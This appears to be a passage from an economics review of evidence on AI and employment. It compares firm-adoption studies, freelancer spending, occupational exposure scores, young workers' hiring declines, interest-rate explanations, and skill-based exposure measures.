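The actual decline was about 0.6 points, so other causes account for at least three quarters of it. This calculation covers only the direct effect of employers encouraging staff to use AI. It leaves out employers that cut hiring because they expected AI to do the work later, whether or not they encouraged anyone to use it.

Kharazian and colleagues, by contrast, found that entry-level headcount rose by 12% at heavy spenders, and that entry-level staff came to make up a larger share of employees. At the lighter spenders, which were larger firms, the entry-level share fell by half a percentage point, a small but statistically significant change. This result gets less attention but is closer to what Hosseini and Lichtinger found. Both studies take their employment data from Revelio Labs, so the difference in results probably reflects which firms they count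 as adopters. A fast-growing company with 27 employees has reasons to hire beginners that an established corporation lacks.

The table compares the four studies. "Junior" means under 30 or early-career in the Danish studies, and in a low-ranking position in the American ones.

| Study | Who counts as an adopter | Data end | Total staff | Junior staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humlum and Vestergaard | Danish workplaces that encourage chatbots | December 2024 | No change | No change in share |
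| Bonin and colleagues | Danish firms that first used AI in 2023 | 2025 | About 8% below trend | Most of the shortfall |
| Hosseini and Lichtinger | US firms that advertised for an AI integrator | March 2025 | No break in trend for senior staff | Down about 9% |
| Kharazian and colleagues | US firms with regular payments to AI suppliers | February 2026 | Up 10% at heavy spenders, no change at others | Up 12% at heavy spenders, no significant change at others |

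### Pay and new tasks

Danish chatbot users earned more than comparable non-users, by about 9% if their employer encouraged chatbots and 4% if it did not. The gaps were just as large before chatbots existed, so chatbots did not cause them. After accounting for these earlier gaps, Humlum and Vestergaard could rule out an average effect on earnings or hours of more than 2%, even though many users reported saving time. Among users, 97.7% said that chatbots had not affected their earnings.

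About 85% of chatbot users said they spent the time they saved on other tasks, and fewer than 10% said they took more breaks. Some of those tasks were new. About 17% of users reported entirely new tasks where the employer had promoted chatbots, compared with about 8% where it had not. Roughly a third of the new AI-related tasks involved checking AI's output or dealing with ethics and compliance, and another quarter involved fitting AI into the firm's work. Even among teachers who had never used a chatbot, one in ten reported extra work because of chatbots, mostly from monitoring pupils' use.

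Humlum and Vestergaard conclude that employers responded to AI by reorganising work rather than changing how much labour they use. This fits their data, but another possible explanation is that the time savings were too small to affect staffing. If each member of a ten-person team saves half an hour a day, the total is less than one full-time post.

Chatbot users were also more likely to move into a new occupation. By December 2024 they worked more hours in their latest occupation than non-users did, by about 4% of a full-time job relative to November 2022. The earnings of users who switched grew 12 percentage points faster than those of other Danish workers, but that figure overstates the effect of chatbots because people often change occupation to earn more. Switching was most common among newcomers to IT support and office work, which need no licence, and did not show up in teaching or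 accounting. This pattern is more interesting for forecasters than the earnings figure, because if chatbots help outsiders to do a job, incumbents may face more competition even when AI replaces none of their tasks.

### Freelancers

Headcount studies leave out people who are not on the payroll. Suppose a firm with ten employees spends $60,000 a year on freelance designers and writers, replaces them with AI, and uses the money to hire an analyst. Its headcount rises by 10%, although it spends no more on labour than before.

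In *Payrolls to Prompts*, Stevens (2026), who works for Ramp, found signs in the company's payment data that some firms had replaced freelancers with AI. The study covered firms that used online labour marketplaces such as Upwork and Fiverr before ChatGPT was released. The marketplaces' share of these firms' total spending fell from 0.66% in late 2021 to 0.14% in the third quarter of 2025, while the share going to OpenAI and Anthropic rose from zero to 2.85%. More than half of the firms that had paid freelancers through a marketplace in the second quarter of 2022 paid none three years later.

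To link the two trends, Stevens compared firms that had depended heavily on freelancers with firms that had barely used them. The most dependent group, which had spent at least three quarters of its money on freelance marketplaces, cut that share by 15 percentage points relative to the least dependent group and raised the share it spent on AI by 0.8 points. Stevens estimates that firms spent 3 cents more on AI for each dollar they cut from freelancers, though these two changes imply about 5 cents. For the next most dependent group, the estimate was 30 cents.

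The 3 cents does not measure the full cost of replacing a dollar's worth of freelance work. A firm that spends 75% of its budget on freelancers in one three-month period has little room to increase that share and is likely to spend less later, with or without AI. Stevens acknowledges that the firms most dependent on freelancers had already reduced their share between late 2021 and the start of 2022. The AI figure also excludes payments to suppliers such as Google and Microsoft, and the cost of employees who now write the prompts and check the results.

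Even so, the drop in freelance spending is large. Freelancers are the easiest workers for a firm to stop paying, because it can stop ordering jobs from them without dismissing anyone. The growing payrolls at heavy AI spenders in the same company's data are therefore consistent with the shrinking payments to freelancers.

### Why the studies disagree

In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) call it promising to compare firms that adopt AI with firms that don't, but they warn of four problems that Chandar and Klein Teeselink describe in *AI and Labor Around the World* (2026). Firms choose whether to adopt, researchers measure adoption poorly, firms react before they adopt, and adopters affect everyone else. Each problem could explain part of the disagreement.

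Selection can produce an apparent effect as large as any in these studies. In the data of Kharazian and colleagues, median headcount growth in the year before adoption was 8.9% at firms that later spent heavily on AI, compared with 1.6% at firms that never adopted it. If both groups had continued at those rates for two years, the heavy spenders would have grown about 15% more than the others even if AI had no effect.

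For this reason, Kharazian and colleagues compare each adopter with firms that had not yet adopted AI but later did. This removes the effect of lasting differences between firms that buy AI and firms that don't. The comparison can still mislead if firms buy AI just as they start to expand. A start-up might raise money from investors in March, subscribe to AI tools in April and hire for the rest of the year. If it were compared with a similar start-up that raised its money a year later, the hiring that investors paid for would look like an effect of AI. About a third of the adopters had venture capital, compared with a tenth of the firms that never adopted. Among heavy spenders, headcount already differed significantly from that of later adopters in 3 of the 11 months tested before adoption. Chance alone would produce about one such month for every two samples.

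Selection can also work in the other direction. A company that hired too many people during the pandemic may freeze junior hiring and look for savings from AI at the same time. Hosseini and Lichtinger tested one such explanation, that adopters were more sensitive to the rise in interest rates in 2022 and 2023. They found no evidence that junior employment at adopters had responded more strongly to earlier monetary policy surprises than at other firms. That makes interest rates a less likely explanation but doesn't rule out other reasons for a hiring freeze.

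Measurement errors mostly bias estimates towards zero. Researchers who identify AI use from job advertisements or invoices miss employees who use free chatbots, so many firms in the comparison group use AI too. Humlum and Vestergaard found that 76% of workers had used a chatbot where the employer encouraged it but did nothing else, compared with 41% where the employer did nothing, a difference of 35 percentage points. If the effect on employment were proportional to use, comparing the two kinds of workplace would capture only about a third of the effect of going from no users to all users. A 2% limit on the effect of encouragement would then allow an effect of almost 6% from full use.

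The studies also define AI adoption differently. A workplace that encourages chatbots may have done nothing else, while a firm that advertises for an AI integrator plans to change how it works. The official survey that Bonin and colleagues used asks about AI in general, not only chatbots. The larger effects in studies with stricter definitions are consistent with the idea that only deep use matters, but those definitions also pick out different firms.

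The Danish survey of chatbot users ended two years after ChatGPT appeared, and none of the four studies in the table extends beyond February 2026. An estimate for the AI of 2024 is poor evidence about what firms can do with later models. But a later end date does not guarantee a larger effect. Kharazian and colleagues have the most recent data and are the only ones to find growth.

Finally, AI may also affect firms that do not adopt it, so they are not a neutral baseline for comparison. An adopter may grow at its rivals' expense, as in the town with ten bookkeeping firms. Adopters and non-adopters may also both shrink if firms stop hiring because they expect AI to improve, and comparing them would then show no difference. Humlum and Vestergaard argue that the first problem is small in Denmark, since adopters that have not grown cannot have taken much business from rivals, but this reasoning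 does not address the second problem.

Employment losses at firms that adopt AI can likewise be absent from economy-wide figures. Bonin and colleagues found that industries with more adopters grew more slowly, but that employment at firms without AI developed well and young people's employment rate showed no clear break. They infer that AI is spreading slowly enough for workers who would have joined an adopter to find jobs elsewhere. If so, the same cut in hiring would do more harm once most employers had adopted AI, because fewer firms without AI would be left to hire those workers.

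Better data on what firms change when they adopt AI would help to choose between these explanations. Chequer and colleagues have linked US tax records for 2024 to a Census survey in which firms reported whether they used chatbots and what changes, if any, they had made to do so, such as retraining staff or hiring experts. Once the Census Bureau clears the results for release, the researchers will be able to compare workers at firms that only bought a subscription with workers at firms that reorganised.

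## How well occupation scores have predicted employment

Data on which firms use AI cover only a few years. Researchers have been scoring whole occupations for much longer, and some of their forecasts are now old enough to check.

### Three earlier forecasts

Frey and Osborne (2013), in *The Future of Employment*, estimated the probability that computers could take over each of 702 occupations. They classified 70 by hand and used a statistical model to extend those judgements to the rest. They estimated that about 47% of US employment was at high risk of automation, perhaps within a decade or two. They gave bookkeeping clerks a probability of 98%.

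In 2025 the US still had about 1.5 million bookkeeping clerks. The OECD's *What happened to jobs at high risk of automation* covers 21 countries over a decade. Employment grew in all of them, by 18% in low-risk jobs and 6% in high-risk jobs. Cedefop's *Assessing the employment impact of technological change and automation* reports that employment in occupations earlier research had identified as fully automatable fell by an average of just 2% over five years.

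High-risk jobs grew more slowly, so rankings of this kind contained some information. People who read the 47% as a forecast of job losses were mistaken, because Frey and Osborne had made "no attempt to estimate the number of jobs that will actually be automated". Some of their judgements about what machines could do were also doubtful. An opinion piece in IndustryWeek points out that the jobs at risk included fashion models, school bus drivers and barbers. Even if every judgement had been right, the scores would have left out what automation costs, which firms adopt it and how demand responds.

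The economist Alan Blinder had made a similar estimate for offshoring in 2007. He ranked occupations by how easily people abroad could do the work, and concluded that firms could move 22% to 29% of US jobs within a decade or two. In 2019 Adam Ozimek, an economist at Upwork, checked 26 occupations that Blinder had considered highly offshorable. Fifteen had gained jobs over the previous decade and eleven had lost them. More people in these occupations were working from home, so Blinder was right that much of the work could leave the office. His estimate failed as a forecast because firms that could have moved the work abroad often kept it in the US.

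Hinton's 2016 remark about radiologists was closer to a forecast because it named an occupation and a date. By 2026 it had proved wrong, even though the technology had arrived, because Hinton generalized from one task to the whole job and overlooked the growing demand for scans.

### A dozen scores against unemployment records

Three famous forecasts may not be typical. Frank, Ahn and Moro (2025), in *AI exposure predicts unemployment risk*, tested a dozen scores against the same outcome, including those of Frey and Osborne, Webb, and Eloundou and colleagues. For each broad occupational group, US state and month from 2010 to 2020, they calculated

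unemployment risk = people claiming unemployment benefits ÷ (people claiming benefits + people employed)

Frey and Osborne's score explained 0.1% of the variation in this risk, and the best single score explained 10.7%. A statistical model that combined the scores, with a weight fitted for each, explained 29.8%. Education, skills, location and time explained 57.4% on their own and 75.5% with the scores added.

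Frank and colleagues take the improvement as evidence that technology contributes to unemployment, but the model's weights are a reason for caution. Several are negative, including the one for the 2023 language-model ratings, so in the combined model higher exposure on that score is associated with less unemployment. Much of the variation also probably consists of lasting differences between occupations. Construction workers usually claim unemployment benefits more often than programmers, regardless of AI, so a score that separates the two will predict unemployment risk without measuring any effect of technology. The data also end before most people had used a language model. The study is a good reason not to rely on one score, but it does not show that a combination of scores can forecast the effects of today's AI.

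### The payroll study

The most prominent evidence on today's AI comes from ADP, the largest US payroll company. Brynjolfsson and colleagues followed 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers a month at a fixed set of firms from January 2021 to June 2026. They used the 2023 ratings to sort occupations into five groups by exposure.

Total employment at these firms rose by about 6% between November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and June 2026. In the most exposed fifth of occupations it rose by about 4%. The study therefore found no sign of widespread job losses.

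The picture for workers aged 22 to 25 was very different. Their employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and rose by about 10% in the other three. If it had kept pace in the exposed occupations, it would have reached 110% of its starting level instead of 89%, so the shortfall is

1 − (0.89 ÷ 1.10) = 19%

By the same calculation, high-risk jobs in the OECD data finished the decade 10% behind low-risk ones, even though the number of high-risk jobs grew. The shortfall is relative, so it can occur without any jobs disappearing.

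Experienced workers showed no comparable gap. Employment of people aged 35 to 49 grew by about 10% in the two most exposed fifths of occupations. The gap for young workers widened from 15% in July 2025 to 19% in June 2026. Base pay hardly diverged, although the data exclude bonuses and shares.

The gap arose because firms hired fewer young workers into exposed occupations. The rate at which young workers in these occupations left their jobs fell at least as much as it did in less exposed occupations.

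Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested whether the kind of AI use mattered, using Anthropic's records of Claude conversations, which separate requests to do a task from requests for help with it. Among 22- to 25-year-olds, employment growth was about 10 percentage points lower in occupations where the share of requests to do a task was one standard deviation higher. This difference shrank steadily with age. Requests for help were associated with slightly higher employment among workers over 40 and no clear difference among young workers.

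This is the study's best evidence that AI is involved, because rising interest rates or a shift to remote work would not obviously affect occupations differently depending on how people use Claude in them. But the comparison is still between occupations, and customer service, for example, may differ from other work in many ways besides how easily people can delegate it to a chatbot.

### Where the gap shrinks

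Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their results descriptive and list several reasons for caution. The table shows how far employment growth for 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell behind growth in the least exposed fifth, after the researchers accounted for other differences between the occupations. The estimates come from firms with data going back to 2018.

| Differences accounted for | Gap in growth, percentage points |
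|---|---|
| None | 17.9 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 17.8 |
| Remote work | 15.2 |
| Share of workers with a degree | 9.1 |
| All three | 8.0 |

Controlling for education halves the gap, and with all three controls the estimate is no longer statistically significant. The smaller estimate is more accurate if the pandemic damaged students' learning or if the market for graduates weakened for other reasons. But if AI is best at the kind of knowledge that people acquire through formal study, controlling for education removes part of the effect that the researchers want to measure. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore treat the estimates with and without the education control as two ends of a range.

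Young employment in exposed occupations was also changing differently before ChatGPT. Relative to the least exposed occupations, it rose by about 13 percentage points between 2018–2019 and mid-2020, then fell by about 30. By November 2022, roughly the first 13 points of that fall had reversed the pandemic boom. The end of the boom can explain that part of the fall, but not the other 17 points, which took young employment below its 2018–2019 relative level.

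National surveys give a much smaller gap. Between 2022 and 2024, employment of young workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell behind that in the least exposed fifth by 13 points in the payroll data, but by only 2 points in the American Community Survey, a large Census Bureau survey. The 2-point gap is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The two sources nearly agree for professional, information and financial services (23 and 21 points) and differ most for education, health and public administration. Changes in how the Census Bureau weights its survey may explain part of the difference. The payroll sample also contains too many large firms and exposed occupations to represent the whole economy, so the 19% figure can't be generalized to all young Americans.

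### Interest rates and an ageing workforce

The best-known rival explanation is that borrowing became more expensive. In *Looking for the Ladder*, Iscenko and Curto Millet (2026), both economists at Google, analysed 238 million US job advertisements. Advertisements for the most exposed occupations peaked in March and April 2022, as the Federal Reserve began its steepest series of interest rate rises in four decades and more than six months before ChatGPT was released.

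They also doubt that firms could have replaced junior staff so quickly. In an earlier version of the payroll study, almost half of the decline in employment for young software engineers and customer service workers had occurred by June 2023. OpenAI didn't release the interface that lets firms build ChatGPT into their own software until March 2023, and it released a version of ChatGPT with security assurances for companies that August.

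In *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) accept that other factors probably contributed to the decline before 2024. When they compared workers within the same firm, to remove the effect of shocks that hit a whole company, the decline became significant only in 2024. Their August version adds that these within-firm results are sensitive to how they process the data.

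They are less persuaded about interest rates. On a published measure of sensitivity to rate changes, occupations exposed to AI score below average, while construction scores high and is barely exposed. The control for interest rates therefore makes almost no difference in the table. But the measure uses pre-2020 data, relates mostly to industries that make goods, and does not distinguish young workers from old, so it may miss the effect of expensive borrowing on a software company that depends on investors. Iscenko and Curto Millet note that about 38% of workers in the most exposed fifth are in information, finance, or professional and technical services, compared with under 2% in the least exposed fifth.

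Iscenko and Curto Millet also argue that a general hiring freeze can look like a decline specific to entry-level jobs. Suppose that an occupation has equal numbers of workers at every age from 22 to 65, and that for one year employers hire nobody and dismiss nobody. The group aged 22 to 25 shrinks by a quarter because no new 22-year-olds join it, while every older group stays the same size because younger colleagues age into it. In the advertisements, junior and senior vacancies in exposed occupations had fallen roughly in parallel since spring 2022.

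Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that firms cut hiring of exposed young workers by more than this mechanism implies, and that a similar gap appears in jobs that don't require a degree, where people start work younger. They also stress that the gap kept widening long after interest rates peaked.

That last reply is weaker than it seems, because a single early shock could produce a gap that widened until 2026, provided that hiring never recovered. Suppose that 100 people a year enter an occupation at age 22, and that the number drops to 80 in spring 2022 and stays there. The group aged 22 to 25 then shrinks by 20 a year, from 400 in spring 2022 to 320 in spring 2026. If the gap is still widening in 2027 or 2028, this explanation will be much harder to defend.

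### Unemployment before ChatGPT

*AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues, 2026) reached a similar conclusion about timing from different data. It extended the unemployment insurance records to October 2025 and found that unemployment risk in exposed occupations began to rise in early 2022 and levelled off after ChatGPT appeared.

They also tested how much of this movement interest rates could explain. In a model that ignores interest rates, exposure after ChatGPT is associated with a large and highly significant rise in unemployment risk. Once the model allows exposed occupations to respond differently to interest rates, exposure after ChatGPT explains almost nothing more. A researcher who uses November 2022 as a starting date could therefore easily blame AI for something else. But interest rates were high in the same years that AI spread through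 offices, and with only 22 broad occupational groups, some of AI's effect may be mistaken for an effect of interest rates.

Factors other than interest rates could also explain the payroll gap. Technology firms hired heavily during the pandemic and then cut back, and a US tax change in 2022 made it more expensive to employ software developers. Critics' other explanations include overhiring and remote work, according to Fortune (2026). The gap hardly changes when Brynjolfsson and colleagues leave out technology firms or computer occupations, so overhiring in that industry is unlikely to explain most of it.

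Unemployment records are also poorly suited to detecting an effect on hiring, because a graduate who never gets a first job usually can't claim unemployment benefits and has no previous occupation to report. The same problem affects a study by Eckhardt and Goldschlag, which found that unemployment rose less in exposed occupations and which Brookings contrasts with the payroll study. Both results could be correct if firms hired fewer beginners but kept their existing staff.

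Frank and colleagues therefore also examined 10.6 million LinkedIn profiles. Graduates from 2021 onward entered the most exposed jobs at lower rates than earlier classes, and for the classes of 2021 and 2022 the shortfall began before ChatGPT's release. Recent graduates were also underrepresented in well-paid jobs in general, so the shortfall was not specific to exposed work. This fits a broadly weaker job market for graduates, which would also explain why education accounts for half of the payroll gap.

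### Scores that rise as AI improves

A fixed score from 2023 can't show whether employment responds as AI gets better. In the November 2026 version of *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes*, Dominski, Boes and Lee rated each occupation's exposure at four stages of AI: older machine learning, chatbots, reasoning models and agents, which can carry out a series of steps on their own. Average exposure rose at each stage, from 12 out of 100 to 27, then 36, then 45. They used the Current Population Survey, the official monthly survey of about 60,000 households, to test whether employment changed more in occupations where exposure rose more.

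Between the first half of 2023 and the first half of 2026, total employment did not change significantly in occupations where exposure rose more. But the number of workers under 30 fell by about 8% for each standard deviation (about 12 points) that exposure rose. The same comparison for the years before ChatGPT found almost no relationship. Unemployment among young workers did not rise in these occupations, which again suggests that firms hired fewer of them.

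These results, from a nationally representative survey, agree with the payroll study about age and hiring. But they complicate the explanation based on the graduate job market, because the decline was concentrated among young people without a degree, for whom it was about 10%. The estimated decline for young graduates was about 3%, too imprecise to distinguish from zero, and graduates aged 30 to 49 gained jobs in the same occupations. Similarly, the payroll data show a clear gap between more and less exposed occupations where few workers are graduates, but only a small gap where many are.

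The decline came mostly from office work. Customer service representatives account for 35% of the drop in young workers in the most exposed quarter of occupations, and bookkeeping clerks for 5% to 8%. Computer and mathematical occupations contributed only 2% of the overall estimate, although AI advanced most there. About two fifths of the estimate comes from occupations whose exposure rose less than average, such as nursing, where employment of young workers held up or grew. A shortage of nurses could therefore make AI look more harmful to office workers than it is.

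The size of the decline is also uncertain. The estimate was about 3% for the three years ending in the last quarter of 2025, and about 8% for the three years ending in the first quarter of 2026. AI agents came into wide use around then, but the survey has few young workers in each occupation, so part of the jump may be due to chance. Accounting for each occupation's share of remote work reduces the 8% estimate to between 4% and 6%, and most of those lower estimates are only weakly significant.

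Dominski and colleagues also tried two older scores in place of their own. The 2023 ratings by Eloundou and colleagues gave a decline of about 10%, and a score by Felten and colleagues gave about 9%. The 2023 ratings also matched workers' reports of AI use about as well as the new score did. The updated scores are useful for following AI's progress, but they have not yet been better than the older ones at identifying which occupations would lose young workers.

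### From an occupation to one firm

These estimates are averages over many occupations, and individual occupations vary widely around them. In the payroll data, employment of young workers rose in about 30% of the most exposed fifth of occupations, compared with about 60% of the least exposed fifth. Predicting a fall in every occupation in the first group and growth in every occupation in the second would have been right about two thirds of the time. In the household survey, the rise in exposure and twelve characteristics of the workforce together explained only 8% of the variation in changes in young workers' employment. Some of the remaining variation is sampling noise, but exposure alone is still a weak basis for predicting what will happen to a particular occupation.

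An average for an occupation is even less informative about a single firm. Suppose ten firms each employ ten bookkeepers, and the total falls from 100 to 90. Every firm may have lost one bookkeeper, one firm may have closed its bookkeeping department, or five firms may have grown to twelve bookkeepers while the other five shrank to six. The exposure score and the fall in employment are the same in all three cases. Only data on the firms could show which of them used AI, and the payroll study has none. In Denmark, where researchers could observe employers, early-career jobs declined no more at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use than at other workplaces.

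A gap between occupations also can't be converted directly into lost jobs. Suppose 100 young people work in exposed occupations and 100 in other occupations, and ten move from the first group to the second. The groups now have 90 and 110 members, a relative shortfall of 18%, yet everyone has a job. The changes in the payroll data are similar, with a fall of 11% in exposed occupations and a rise of 10% in the others, and total employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by only about 2%. Young workers may still have lost out, because employment in every older age group grew over the same period, but the 19% gap doesn't measure how many young workers are out of work because of AI.

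### Why the split by age matters

The most consistent finding in the American data is that the prospects of younger and older workers in the same occupation diverge. Exposure scores can't predict this because a 23-year-old bookkeeper and a 50-year-old one have the same score. Studies that look only at an occupation's total employment are likely to miss it. If people aged 22 to 25 make up 8% of an occupation and their number is 19% lower than it would have been, the total is only 1.5% lower, which ordinary changes in demand could easily hide.

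Comparing ages within an occupation also helps rule out some causes. If customers had stopped buying bookkeeping, firms would have needed fewer bookkeepers of every age. The comparison can't rule out a general hiring freeze, which affects the young first for the reason Iscenko and Curto Millet give. To separate the effect of a freeze from that of AI, researchers would need to know whether firms stopped hiring beginners for particular tasks that AI had taken over, or stopped hiring altogether.

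## Sorting exposure by type of skill instead of occupation

An exposure score can distinguish a young bookkeeper's prospects from an older one's only if it measures what each contributes. One way is to rate tasks by the kind of skill they need, then add up the ratings for the tasks each person does.

Job titles are a poor guide to the work people do, because two bookkeepers can have different duties and people with different titles can use the same skills. Bookkeepers, proofreaders and insurance underwriters all compare documents with a standard and decide whether they meet it. If AI became good at this, it could change all three occupations. A forecaster who knew how AI affects each type of skill could also make some predictions about new jobs that official lists don't yet include.

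Researchers disagree about which skills to separate. The main proposals are to separate textbook knowledge from experience, hard tasks from easy ones, or producing work from checking it. OpenAI's measure of human necessity is related, but it is based on why a person must be involved rather than what skill the person uses.

### Scoring three bookkeepers

Gan (2026), in *Execution and Evaluation*, rates tasks from 0 to 100 by how far they consist of execution, which means producing or performing something, such as entering data or drafting a report. A low rating means that the task is mostly evaluation, or judging whether something is correct and fit for use. With such ratings, a score for one person would be

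execution score = sum of (share of working time × execution rating of the task)

The table applies this to three hypothetical bookkeepers, using invented ratings. Matching invoices has a low rating because the bookkeeper compares two documents and decides whether they agree.

| | Execution rating | Junior | Senior | Invoice specialist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entering transactions | 90 | 50% | 5% | 5% |
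| Matching invoices | 20 | 10% | 10% | 55% |
| Reconciling bank records | 30 | 10% | 35% | 20% |
| Preparing payroll | 80 | 25% | 5% | 5% |
| Answering clients' questions | 40 | 5% | 45% | 15% |
| Occupation's exposure score | | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| Own time on exposed tasks | | 60% | 15% | 60% |
| Execution score | | 72 | 39 | 32 |

All three have the same occupational exposure score because AI can speed up two of the five tasks, entering transactions and matching invoices. The execution score separates the junior from the senior, but so does the time each spends on exposed tasks. Skill scores are appealing largely because they measure individual people's work, but a forecaster could do that with ordinary exposure ratings.

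The junior and the invoice specialist both spend 60% of the week on exposed tasks, but the junior mostly produces records and the specialist mostly checks them. If AI replaces execution more readily than evaluation, the junior is at greater risk despite their equal exposure.

Published skill scores don't allow either comparison. O*NET doesn't describe junior and senior work separately, so Gan gives each occupation a single score, in which core tasks count double. Gan suggests that job advertisements or employers' records of seniority could supply the missing information.

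### Codified and tacit knowledge

A bookkeeper can learn the rules for depreciation from a textbook, but has to work with clients to learn which ones tend to forget receipts. The rules are codified knowledge, which people have standardised and written down. Knowing the clients' habits is tacit knowledge, which comes from practice, mentoring and repeated exposure to real situations. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI replaces codified knowledge more easily and makes tacit knowledge more valuable. That could explain why young workers in exposed occupations have fallen behind, since recent graduates have had little time to acquire tacit knowledge.

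To examine this, they built two indices for each occupation. The codified index combines the formal education a job requires with how much it uses knowledge and skills people learn through formal teaching, such as mathematics, law and analysing data. The tacit index combines the work experience and on-the-job training a job requires with how much it uses knowledge and skills people learn by doing, such as mechanical knowledge, resolving conflicts and coaching others.

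Entry-level employment grew more slowly in occupations that rely more on codified knowledge, while mid-career and senior employment grew faster in occupations that rely more on tacit knowledge. Only the tacit-knowledge result remains statistically significant after controlling for the share of graduates in each occupation.

The codified index partly measures education, so the result based on it, like the payroll gap, could reflect either AI or a weak market for graduates. The tacit result is stronger, although employers may have favoured experienced staff for reasons unrelated to AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues call both results suggestive and non-causal. They measured the knowledge that occupations require, not what individual workers know, so the evidence about younger and older workers comes from comparing age groups across occupations.

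Other researchers combine tacit knowledge with other characteristics. *A theory-based AI automation exposure index* (2025) includes it in an exposure score with components such as the abundance of data. *AI and jobs*, the review by del Rio-Chanona and colleagues, separates simple tasks from complex ones by the knowledge they need, how clear their goals are, how much they depend on other tasks, and how much context they require. By these criteria, preparing payroll is fairly simple, but advising a client whether to borrow is complex, because a bookkeeper who knows every relevant rule may still not know what the client wants.

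### Expert and inexpert tasks

David Autor and Neil Thompson, whose theory Gans applied to accounting clerks, sort tasks by how much expertise they need compared with the rest of the job. They set out the theory in *Expertise* (Autor and Thompson, 2026), and lecture slides from MIT (2026) summarise its predictions for an occupation that loses a quarter of its tasks:

| Tasks automated | Productivity | Average expertise | Employment | Pay |
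|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | Up | Down | Up | Flat or down |
| Inexpert | Up | Up | Flat or down | Up |

Suppose the expertise needed for the five bookkeeping tasks is rated 1 for entering transactions, 2 for matching invoices, 3 for payroll, 4 for reconciling bank records and 5 for answering clients' questions, for an average of 3. If AI automates 40% of the tasks by taking over transactions and invoices, the average for the remaining tasks rises to 4, so fewer people qualify and pay can rise. If it automates the same share by taking over reconciliation and clients' questions, the average falls to 2, so more people qualify and pay can fall.

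The prediction about easy tasks depends on treating a job's skill requirement as the average of what its tasks require. If the requirement were set only by the hardest task, answering clients' questions, automating transaction entry would exclude nobody, because every bookkeeper could already do that task. The average makes more sense where a firm tolerates some weakness in a task that takes up little of the week. A bookkeeper who is poor with clients may be good enough when clients take up a fifth of the time, but not when they take up a third.

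Autor and Thompson also point out that a task can be expert in one occupation and inexpert in another. Reconciling bank records may be among a clerk's hardest tasks and an accountant's easiest, so automating it could lower pay for clerks and raise it for accountants. This makes it hard to replace occupations with skill types, because the same task has to be classified differently depending on the job.

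The researchers measured expertise by analysing the language of task descriptions, according to MIT Sloan. Descriptions with specialised terms, such as those for operating diagnostic imaging equipment, tend to indicate more expertise than descriptions of greeting customers or boxing light items. The researchers followed more than 300 occupations from 1980 to 2018. Jobs that lost simpler tasks became more specialised and often better paid, even as employment fell. When jobs lost expert tasks, more people entered them and wages tended to fall. Thompson gives the example of taxi drivers, whose detailed knowledge of local streets once distinguished them from other drivers.

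This evidence is about earlier technologies, but it covers almost four decades and includes tests of both pay and employment. *Beyond Job Displacement* (Autor and Thompson, 2026) uses the same mechanism to explain how one technology can increase inequality by making some elite occupations harder to enter while opening others to more people.

### Job advertisements in 39 countries

Klein Teeselink and Carey (2026) looked for the same pattern after the release of ChatGPT. According to King's College London's *Study identifies key elements which determine impact of AI on jobs* (2026), they analysed hundreds of millions of job advertisements in 39 countries. Advertisements for highly exposed occupations fell by 6.1% on average, but pay depended on which tasks were exposed. A human resources specialist who hands the paperwork to AI can concentrate on difficult disputes between staff, which fewer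 people can handle. AI may instead be able to do the most demanding part of a junior software engineer's job.

Sources differ in how strongly they state the pay result. King's College London says wages rise where AI can do the easier tasks and fall where it can do the harder ones. Hosseini and Lichtinger (2026), in *Generative AI and Occupational Entry Barriers*, say only that advertised wages rose in the first case and did not rise in the second. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* describes the increase as slight, over two and a half years. In an interview with Singh (2026), *Bouke Klein Teeselink on AI, Automation, & the Future of Work*, Klein Teeselink calls the evidence early and describes a comparison between jobs with the same number of exposed tasks. That comparison is better evidence that pay grew at different rates in the two kinds of job than that pay fell outright.

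The employment evidence fits the theory less well. Lund and colleagues report that automation predicted job losses only when it lowered the expertise required, whereas in Autor and Thompson's model employment rises in that case. Job advertisements may be a poor test of this prediction, since an employer with more qualified applicants may fill each post sooner and advertise less. Even so, the study doesn't confirm both halves of the theory.

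Job advertisements fell more in countries with strict employment protection and less in those with good digital infrastructure. Employers who doubt that they will need someone in three years may hesitate to hire where dismissal is difficult. But Klein Teeselink and Carey compared only 39 countries, so they had limited statistical power to establish either difference.

Advertised pay also isn't the pay people receive. Base pay hardly diverged in the US payroll data, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that either gains in some jobs offset losses in others or employers are slow to change pay. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would have to divide the exposed occupations by which of their tasks AI can do, then compare pay.

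### How many more people could do the job

AI can also make a task easier without taking it over. Hosseini and Lichtinger try to capture both effects by estimating how many more people could qualify for each occupation. They had language models rate the expertise needed for 19,265 tasks without AI and with an AI assistant. They also estimated which tasks AI could remove.

Suppose a job requires an expertise level of 60, which 300 out of 1,000 workers reach. If AI lowers the requirement to 50, which 420 workers reach, the potential supply shift is the extra 120 people. For a highly specialised surgeon, an equally large drop might increase the pool only from 5 people to 20, because so few workers are close to qualifying. The estimated supply shift therefore grows with an occupation's expertise but drops sharply at the very top.

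The supply shift varies substantially between occupations with nearly identical exposure scores, so the new measure contains different information, but that doesn't show the information is correct. Hosseini and Lichtinger found some support for the ratings in records of Claude use. People more often delegated tasks rated as ones AI could remove, and more often used AI to learn about tasks rated as ones it could make easier. Hosseini and Lichtinger still warn that estimates of how AI changes expertise are hard to validate.

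In their model, an occupation's pay rises with AI's effect on productivity and falls as more people qualify for the work. Productivity gains are larger in expert occupations, which widens pay gaps, while lower entry barriers narrow them. The productivity effect is larger in their calibration, so inequality between occupations increases overall. A separate version that includes the cost of retraining suggests that about 80% of the long-run effect of lower barriers arrives within nine years. Neither version is tested against actual wage changes.

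### Producing work and checking it

Klein Teeselink told Singh that he now has AI write his code and then checks whether it is correct. He may no longer need a research assistant to write code, but he expects much more demand for people who can find mistakes in it. Gan separates execution from evaluation to capture this contrast.

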